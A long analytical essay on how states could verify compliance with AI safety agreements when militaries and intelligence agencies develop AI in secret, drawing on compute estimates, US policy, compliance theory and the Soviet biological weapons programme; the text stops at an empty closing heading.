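# Verifying compliance with AI safety rules in secret state programmes

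## What has to be verified, and why outsiders cannot see it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule it has agreed to. Governments have applied it to missiles, nuclear material and chemical plants for decades, and researchers are now studying how it could apply to artificial intelligence (AI). The rules under discussion include limits on how large a system a state may train, safety tests before use, human control of weapons and the reporting of accidents. A government can usually compel its companies to give inspectors access. Its armed forces and intelligence services are harder to check, because they develop and use AI in secret and the state's promises may not cover them. An *unmonitored programme* is state AI research or deployment, usually classified, that no outside party can observe directly.

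Suppose two states agree not to deploy a powerful AI model before testing whether it helps people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, starts from a very similar rule. State A's companies run the tests and publish the results. State A also has a classified laboratory, where a defence agency takes one of the tested commercial models, trains it further on code for cyberattacks and hands it to a military unit without testing it again. State B reads the published reports and finds them in order. To detect the breach, B would have to learn that the laboratory exists, that the model there differs from the tested one, and that soldiers are using it. It would also have to learn that nobody ran the tests, which satellite images cannot show.

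### Training, running and counting

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, code or images and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Running the model, or inference, means calculating an answer to a request without changing the parameters. Both training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and AI chips do huge numbers of these at once. A data centre is a building that houses the chips with the power, cooling and cabling they need.

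Analysts call the amount of calculation compute and count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of that peak would finish the job in roughly ninety days. (Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.)

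Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it, about two operations per parameter for each token. If each parameter occupies one byte, the whole model fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. Large training runs stand out because they need very fast links between chips and have characteristic patterns of power draw, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of verification research from a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. But most chips that can run a model can also train one, so someone has to check a state's claim that it is only running models. Small-scale use may fall outside the main technical proposals altogether. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips over several months, and State A's laboratory, with a borrowed model and a few racks of servers, could stay well below that.

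### What each kind of rule leaves behind

| Rule | Physical trace | Documentary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training size | Thousands of chips on fast links, with matching power and cooling | Chip sales, electricity contracts, activity logs |
| Tests before deployment | Hardly any | Test reports, a digital fingerprint of the tested model, date of first use |
| Human control of weapons | Operator consoles and stop controls, for anyone allowed near them | Design files, target-selection logs, review approvals |
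| Incident reporting | The damage, if a victim notices it | Incident logs, internal messages, notices to other parties |

A limit on training size is the easiest of these to check from outside, which is why drafts of AI treaties tend to set thresholds in FLOP. But training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, as MIRI acknowledges, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips.

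A state could evade testing rules by submitting a weaker model for the test and deploying a stronger one. One remedy is to run both test and deployment inside a sealed part of the chip that can confirm the parameters are identical, though MIRI doubts that today's chips would withstand a well-resourced state. The tests themselves are also immature. Baker and colleagues caution that even if a state proves its model scored below some limit on a risk test, somebody still has to show that the limit makes anyone safer. This caution applies to every row of the table.

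For weapons, the best evidence would be internal records. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require the Pentagon to keep records of target-selection data and logic, give operators ways to intervene or shut a system down, and keep a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill was still unfinished in mid-November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Even if Congress passes it, the Pentagon will hold the records.

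Another problem is that the draft repeats an existing Pentagon requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear meaning. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreement even on what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for extending the definition to the software that links sensors, decisions and strikes. Even with every log, an inspector would not know whether four seconds of human review per target satisfied the rule.

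Incident reports depend on the party that had the incident, or another that knows about it, to disclose it. For example, OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a June breach of an Australian government portal and told the government in September.

### Verification and its substitutes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as tools or processes that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. This definition is suitably modest because it requires only an increase in confidence.

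Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The verifier has to establish that the work a state reports, or declares, is what the state claims it is, and that there is no undeclared work. The second task requires accounting for all the computing at known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. Both tasks are necessary, because even a perfect audit of ten declared data centres would not reveal an eleventh. An unmonitored programme could escape either check by occupying an undeclared facility or by using part of a declared one that the state refuses to open on grounds of secrecy.

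Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. They suggest that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. I think this works only if the treaty gives states an acceptable way to protect unrelated secrets. Otherwise a state that follows the rules will refuse too, and the other side can infer very little from a refusal.

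A state that cannot get inside another's secret programme can fall back on *national technical means*, its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, used without the other side's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union gave these means a legal footing in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, where each promised not to interfere with the other's. President Trump has already told the Director of National Intelligence, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten US security. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among six possible layers of verification. A state can use it alone, but third parties cannot easily check the findings and nobody knows how well it would work on AI.

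*Confidence-building measures* are voluntary steps, such as a notification or a hotline, that lower suspicion without proving compliance. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European and North American states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. Such notices reduce the risk that one side mistakes an exercise for an attack, but a state that sends every one on time could still be breaking other rules.

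In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles, so the rules closest to military use are also the hardest to verify.

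### Where the present rules stop

Most existing AI law does not cover secret state work. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because this exclusion depends on a system's purpose, it covers private contractors as well as ministries. If an agency later uses a military system for civilian purposes, the Act applies to that use. A separate exclusion covers systems and models developed solely for scientific research. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which also opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and does not oblige its parties to apply it to activities that protect national security.

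Governments have dealt with military AI mainly through non-binding declarations. The United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and close to sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. There has also been a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the most recent, in A Coruña on 5 February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed a set of 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed. The United States and China did not, although the United States had been among the roughly 60 states that backed a vaguer blueprint earlier in the series.

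That drop came partly from tension between Washington and its European allies, and partly from unease about endorsing anything more concrete. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries move ahead. Even the signatories agreed to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

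*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that recent UN discussions have added another forum on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a November understanding between the two presidents, which neither side has explained how to apply.

That leaves each state's internal rules. The American ones are unusually public, and they changed a good deal in 2026. In June, Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The privacy group EPIC points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that a framework issued with the older memorandum had prohibited certain uses outright. EPIC complains that the new text gives agencies little idea of how to protect rights in practice.

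The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It set deadlines in early September for an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a governance policy for national security systems and a classified annex. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year. A rival trying to judge American compliance would therefore have to work from a directive that can change every year, without access to the classified annex.

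Waivers add to the difficulty, and the different kinds are easy to confuse. The one-year waivers in NSPM-11 let agencies keep contracts with companies whose conduct conflicts with the memorandum. The trade publication Breaking Defense reports that these include companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. These waivers do not concern safety rules. The 2023 version of the autonomous weapons directive lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review of a new weapon, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense and other reporters that this version did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

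The broadest waiver is at the Department of Homeland Security. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised directive that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must document the reasons and cannot override law or government-wide policy. The directive covers intelligence work and national security systems, so a use that the published rules forbid could be happening there under a valid, documented waiver.

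Suppliers might have served as informal witnesses to secret use. NSPM-11 weakens their position by directing agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also calls for a plan to commission high-security AI computing facilities, so State A's classified laboratory is close to stated American policy.

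### Who can look inside

Some people outside the chain of command do see classified work. In the United States, the intelligence committees of Congress oversee the intelligence agencies, and the defence committees receive annual reports on special access programmes, classified projects with extra limits on who may know of them. For the most sensitive of these, the secretary of defence may limit briefings to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Inspectors general, auditors based inside departments, can demand documents. The secretary can halt an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but Congress must then be told.

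Evaluators with security clearances test the systems themselves. The Senate draft would give this job to the Pentagon's operational test office, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. NSPM-11 directed intelligence and defence officials to write standard testing methods and send them to the White House for review before any publication.

Even if all these people do their jobs well and find nothing wrong at State A's laboratory, State B will receive at most a sentence or two in a public report, because the evidence is secret. The overseers will have checked the laboratory against domestic law, which allows properly documented waivers, and they may never have looked at what A promised B. They are also citizens of A, with their own reasons to protect an advantage over B. Most seriously, B would expect to read the same report if A were cheating and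 had hidden it from the committee. American officials would not accept such an assurance from a Chinese agency about a Chinese military laboratory, and Beijing has no better reason to accept one from Congress.

An adverse finding is more credible than a favourable one, because it harms the government that makes it. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered the destruction of such stocks in 1970. Foreign governments had good reason to believe this, but they learned of it five years after the order.

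## What a public record says about secret conduct

State B cannot see into State A's classified laboratory, but it can see how A behaves elsewhere. A's *public record* is what it has publicly said and done about rules it accepted, including the results of past inspections. If A has kept its trade treaties, published its safety tests and let inspectors into its chemical plants, B might expect the laboratory to follow the AI safety rules too. How far B should trust that expectation depends partly on why states keep agreements, which scholars have disputed for more than thirty years.

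### Why states keep agreements

After the Second World War, realists dominated the study of international relations. They held that states seek power and security and keep a promise only while it serves those ends, which left little reason to study compliance. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) describes how interest revived during the 1990s. Much of the argument since then has been about *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), an article by two American lawyers.

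The claim that most states keep most agreements most of the time paraphrases an earlier lawyer, Louis Henkin, though people often credit it to Chayes and Chayes as a finding. They point out that nobody has supplied evidence for it, and they doubt that anyone could. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance score. Chayes and Chayes adopt a general tendency to comply as a working assumption because they find it more useful than the realist assumption for improving treaties.

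Chayes and Chayes give three reasons to assume that states generally comply with treaties. First, officials have limited time, and following an existing rule takes less work than repeatedly recalculating the national interest. Second, states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so they have less cause to break them later. Third, officials generally feel bound by law, so anyone inside a ministry who proposed an outright violation would find it hard to persuade colleagues. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large changes take. They recommend asking the state to explain itself until it runs out of excuses.

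That worked with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States could ask about Krasnoyarsk because it knew the radar was there, and a government can't demand an explanation for a laboratory it has never heard of.

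A second example from the same treaty more closely resembles the case of State A's laboratory. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that the tests stay within the treaty's traditional reading. The Pentagon set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were classified, and they often depended on design features, such as limits on power, that outsiders might not be able to observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. So even where a secret programme had its own lawyers and took the treaty seriously, the other side had no good way to distinguish it from a programme that did neither.

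### Easy treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but question what follows from it. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that has not reduced its support for music, finds about the same low number in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier music. States likewise choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating ones they expect to break.

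They propose measuring *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side expects two periods of retaliation for cheating, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

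By this standard, many arms agreements were shallow. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty of 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%, roughly what both sides already planned. Downs and colleagues concede that some later treaties made much deeper cuts without strong enforcement, including the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. They discount these cases because the Soviet system was then collapsing, which is reasonable but also convenient for their theory.

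The A Coruña principles on military AI, whose signatories share information only where national security permits, are easy to follow. A state could follow them perfectly and other states would still learn very little about how it would treat a rule that required it to give up a military advantage.

Secrecy makes deep agreements even harder. Tariffs are public, so the victim in the example knows when to retaliate. Suppose instead that the cheat gains *G* from a breach, that the other side discovers it with probability *p*, and that the cheat loses *L* if discovered. Ignoring everything else, the cheat expects to come out ahead whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating.

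### States that would have complied anyway

Even a demanding treaty may attract mainly the states that already meet its demands. Von Stein (2005) tested this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept the article promise, among other things, not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had earlier found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories, and concluded that the legal commitment restrained them.

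von Stein used the same records, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. The raw difference is large. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%, and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. But much of the change came before anyone signed. Among states that eventually joined, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about the last four years before signature. The IMF generally urged members to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so one would expect this.

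Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset. To allow for them, she estimated three equations together, one for whether a state signs and one each for whether signatories and non-signatories restrict payments. An ordinary comparison is fair if the unmeasured influences on signing are unrelated to those on restricting. If the two are negatively correlated, the states most inclined to sign are also the least inclined to restrict, and an ordinary comparison counts a pre-existing difference as an effect of the treaty. For signatories she estimated a correlation of −0.53, which was highly significant. For non-signatories it was −0.34, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

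With this correction, signing made a state 13 points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. Von Stein concludes that the article worked mainly as a screen, because joining took enough political effort to put off governments that did not mean to comply.

In a reply in the same issue of the journal, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain, because only governments that intend to comply will bother to join, and once they have joined they will try harder to avoid a lapse. They also point out that one variable in the signing equation predicts signature almost perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. When they reran the model without its correction for unmeasured selection, the treaty's first-year effect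 rose only from 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each handled the time since a state's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins tried to pair each new signatory with a non-signatory that had behaved the same way over the previous four years and resembled it on many other measures. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a very wide 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1 points. Pairing also cannot rule out unmeasured differences, although Simmons and Hopkins tried to capture political will through membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital.

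The article probably constrained states somewhat, but these data cannot show by how much. Both sides accept that signatories differed from other states before they signed, and this is more useful to State B. It means a signature is some evidence of a state's intentions, provided that signing is hard for states that plan to cheat. The IMF's members had to change their policies openly before they signed, whereas a state planning to cheat would give up almost nothing by signing an AI pledge that leaves out classified work. Both studies also measured conduct that is hard to hide, since exporters tend to notice when a government blocks their payments.

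### Whose reputation is it?

Another reason to trust a public record is that a state with a good reputation has something to lose. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, whose book *How International Law Works* (2008) relies heavily on this idea, defines reputation narrowly in *Formation of Human Rights Treaties, A Response to Alex Geisinger* (2008), a reply to a critic on the law blog Opinio Juris. He means a reputation for complying with international commitments, which lets a state make promises that others believe.

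If that reputation belongs to the state as a whole, one exposed breach at a defence laboratory would make the foreign ministry's next promise on any subject less credible. The ministry would then have good reason to police the laboratory. But it can do so only if it knows what the laboratory is doing, and secrecy rules may prevent its diplomats from finding out. Fear of exposure also gives the laboratory a reason to hide a breach more carefully instead of ending it.

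A reputation might instead belong to a particular government. If so, A's good record may no longer count after the next election. Trump, for example, rescinded the Biden administration's framework on AI in national security. Classified programmes can also outlast the leaders who approved them. A new president could make a promise to B in good faith and only later learn that a laboratory had been breaking it from the start.

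Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has several reputations, which can differ from one treaty to another. If so, even a spotless record on trade or fisheries is little evidence of how a state will behave on military AI. The most relevant record would be how the agency running the laboratory complied with earlier limits on its own work. When the United States and China pledged in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, for example, the people who had to change their behaviour were hackers, and the diplomats' record was a poor guide to what the hackers would do. Often the agency will have no such record, or the record will be classified.

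The political scientist Jonathan Mercer is more sceptical still. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he studied reputations for resolve, meaning a willingness to stand firm in a crisis, and argued that observers attribute conduct to character when they dislike it and to circumstances when they welcome it. He was not writing about treaty compliance, but if the pattern carries over, B will put A's good behaviour down to inspections or convenience and see any breach as a sign of A's true character. A could then keep its promises for years and gain very little trust.

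These views can all be partly right, and the balance probably varies from one pair of states to another. None of them gives B much reason to trust a weapons laboratory on the basis of a diplomat's good record.

### How much the evidence should change B's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Write *C* for "A complies" and *E* for the evidence. Then

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

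Here P(C) is B's belief before it sees the evidence and P(C | E) is its belief afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing this evidence if A complies divided by the probability of seeing it if A cheats. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change B's belief, however reassuring it looks.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. B starts 70% confident that A complies. A complying state has a good public record with probability 0.9, and a cheating state has one with probability 0.7, because its diplomats and companies behave well while its laboratory does not. After B sees a good record, its confidence that A complies rises to (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.84, or 75%. The table applies the same calculation to other evidence, always starting from 70%.

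| What B sees (illustrative) | Probability if A complies | Probability if A cheats | Likelihood ratio | B's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good public record | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 75% |
| Good record, where cheats keep equally good ones | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 70% |
| Clean inspection | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 92% |
| Clean inspection, where half of cheats work at a site nobody inspects | 0.95 | 0.575 | 1.7 | 79% |
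| Failed inspection | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 13% |

The clean inspection is convincing because a cheat would usually fail it. It is much less convincing when inspectors visit only declared sites, as they did in Iraq before 1991. In the fourth row, half of the cheats have moved their forbidden work elsewhere and pass as easily as an honest state. The probability of a clean result under cheating therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575, even if the inspectors do everything right.

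On these numbers, six or seven good public records would give B about as much evidence as one clean inspection, but only if the records were independent of each other. A's published test results, summit speeches and questionnaire answers are not independent if one government decides what goes into all of them, because a cheating government that can produce good test results can probably produce the others too.

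The parties can sometimes improve the ratio by changing the rule. From 1954 an international treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge with their ballast water, but monitoring ships at sea was so difficult that tightening the limits achieved little. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Inspectors in port can see whether a ship has these tanks, so they don't have to rely on a discharge log that a captain can easily falsify. Chayes and Chayes report that compliance with this standard was close to 100%.

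### The breaches nobody found

Past compliance rates are an obvious basis for B's starting figure of 70%, but they leave out every violation that nobody discovered. Suppose 100 states accept a rule, 30 secretly break it, and the other states catch ten of them. A researcher who counts only the known cases will report 90% compliance when the true figure is 70%. In general, if a share *v* of states cheat and investigators find a share *d* of the cheats, measured compliance is 1 − *v* × *d*, which is never lower than the true rate of 1 − *v*.

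A compliance rate measured from public records is an upper estimate if the recorded violations are real, because it leaves out violations that never became public. False accusations lower the measured rate. Successive American administrations sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations, but Chayes and Chayes consider every arms-control charge except the one about Krasnoyarsk debatable. For a classified programme, unreported violations are probably the bigger problem, because the people who know of a breach are ordered not to discuss it.

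A wrong starting figure can mislead B more than misjudging any single piece of evidence. If B uses the measured 90% as its prior and then sees a good public record with a ratio of 1.3, it ends up 92% confident without inspecting anything. In the table, B needed a clean inspection to become that confident.

Downs and colleagues study violations to get around the selection of easy treaties, expecting a less distorted picture. One of their main cases, the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, shows the weakness of this approach. Japan exceeded its limits repeatedly and often in secret (its cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced), and according to a historian they cite, the United States missed most of the Japanese violations at the time. A list of known breaches compiled in 1930 would have omitted most of them. A list compiled in 1980 would likewise have omitted the Soviet biological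 weapons programme, which most of the world knew little about until defectors described it years later.

How much a dataset misses also depends on who collects the information. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that this varies widely between treaty bodies. The nuclear non-proliferation regime has both routine and special inspections, whereas human rights bodies have traditionally relied much more on what governments report about themselves. A treaty without inspectors could show the same compliance rate as one whose members are honest, because its violations go unrecorded.

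None of these studies measures how well a state's public conduct predicts its secret conduct, for AI or anything else. It is hard to see what data such a study could use for AI, because binding AI rules mostly leave out military work and a researcher would need a reasonable number of secret programmes whose conduct later came to light. Older weapons programmes are the nearest substitute, because defectors, inspectors and archives have exposed some of them in detail. But the exposed programmes are a biased sample, since it leaves out those that stayed hidden.

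## The Soviet biological weapons programme

Of the secret programmes that have come to light, the Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the one where the public record misled outsiders most. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but allows research on vaccines and other defences. The Soviet Union negotiated the final text with the United States, and both countries, along with Britain, became the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, the year it took effect, and violated it for more than fifteen years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile from a Washington nonprofit.

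A state that joined the Biological Weapons Convention intending to cheat ran little risk of being caught or punished. The convention has no inspectors and created no organisation to employ them. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders expanded their programme just as the United States was closing its own. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg) recounts that President Nixon ended American offensive work in November 1969 and that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet government at first opposed a separate ban on biological weapons but agreed to one in 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how, at roughly the time of Nixon's decision, Soviet leaders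 chose to build a large programme around new biotechnologies such as genetic engineering.

Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) covers a history of the programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who argue that American intelligence encouraged this belief by spreading false stories of secret weapons work. Moscow appears to have expanded its anthrax production partly as a result. So the American public record did not reassure the Soviet government, even though it was largely accurate on this point, apart from lapses such as the CIA's shellfish toxin.

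### Civilian cover

From about 1973, Biopreparat carried out much of the research. It looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and ran its own institutes and factories. Soviet planners had used similar cover since the 1950s, when they built reserve capacity for germ weapons into new civilian plants. Biopreparat's work included engineering microbes to resist antibiotics, and much of its equipment could also have been used in a vaccine laboratory.

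Estimates of the programme's size differ mainly because they count different things. Biopreparat alone is usually estimated to have had 30,000 to 40,000 staff, five main research institutes and about eight pilot and production plants. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) gives a figure of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff for the whole effort. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military laboratories and nearly fifty institutes and plants working under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

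These figures are least reliable for the military laboratories. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, considers the defence ministry's part of the programme larger and more important than Biopreparat, and says outsiders still know almost nothing about it from open sources. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) likewise places Biopreparat at the edge of the programme, where it supplied expertise and an appearance of respectability. David Kelly was a British microbiologist who took part in all the later site visits.

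### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals that was closed to most foreigners. The first reports reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back over satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring, and found signs of a visit by the defence minister and of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. The declassified reports collected in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that within months the CIA went from citing "insufficient evidence" to finding the circumstantial case compelling.

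Moscow replied in March 1980 that people had eaten contaminated meat. This explanation was hard to dismiss from a distance, because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it in the spring of 1979.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence, and he was sceptical. Most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. US intelligence agencies were soon also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that nobody substantiated. In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented 96 cases as 79 intestinal and 17 skin infections, with none caused by breathing in spores. Meselson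 called their explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The CIA had already dismissed the presentation as continued deception.

Meselson was wrong, though he kept asking to investigate on site. He gave too much weight to case data that the Soviet government had selected. Both an honest government and a dishonest one with competent doctors would have shown the visitors intestinal cases, so these cases were little evidence of whether the government was honest (the likelihood ratio was close to 1).

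*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the team's investigation in the city in June 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team compiled data on 77 patients from other sources: a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate families, the names on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives.

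The team then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and very rarely during the rest of the month. Together with the autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, this evidence left little doubt that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April.

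American intelligence had correctly identified the source but got some details wrong. Its analysts thought that inhaled anthrax killed within days, so they also blamed contaminated meat to explain why deaths continued for weeks. Earlier experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease.

The study did not settle what Compound 19 was doing with anthrax. Meselson and colleagues estimated the size of the release from deaths at a workshop about 2.8 kilometres downwind, where roughly 2% of the workers died. If inhaling 8,000 spores kills half of people and susceptibility varies widely, inhaling about nine would kill 2%. A model of the plume then implies a release of some 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions raise the figure about 150 times, to nearly a gram. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as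 much as 10 kilograms. The difference matters legally because permitted vaccine research could have released a gram, but almost certainly not kilograms.

The evidence of a weapons plant came from people who had known about it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief of the region in 1979. In February 1992 he privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause. He also said he had believed that the defence ministry had scrapped the facility, when it had only moved the work to another region. A senior official could evidently have given a sincere but false assurance about Compound 19.

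Another insider, Kanatjan Alibekov, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He described the site's work as industrial production. After the accident, the Soviet Union built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Washington's public accusations, which began in 1980 and continued through the decade, did not end the programme.

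### Defectors, and seventeen years

British and American intelligence had a large file on the programme by the mid-1980s, but according to Kelly, heads of government paid attention only after a defection. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. His account was detailed enough for Bush and Margaret Thatcher to confront Mikhail Gorbachev with it. Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, so he knew much more of the organisation than Pasechnik.

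The convention took effect on 26 March 1975, and Kelly dates the Soviet violations from that year. Counting from then gives these delays.

| Event | Date | Time since the convention took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax escapes at Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | 4 years |
| Washington presses Moscow about the outbreak | March 1980 | 5 years |
| Pasechnik defects | Late 1989 | About 14½ years |
| Yeltsin admits the violation to Bush | February 1992 | Almost 17 years |
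| Meselson and colleagues publish | November 1994 | More than 19½ years |

The length of the delay depends on who needed convincing. Two governments had a credible witness after fourteen and a half years, while everyone else had to wait at least until Yeltsin's admission. The argument continued inside Russia even after that. In 1998 a defence ministry general still denied that Compound 19 had caused the outbreak and suggested that someone might have staged it to discredit the institute.

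### Visits by agreement

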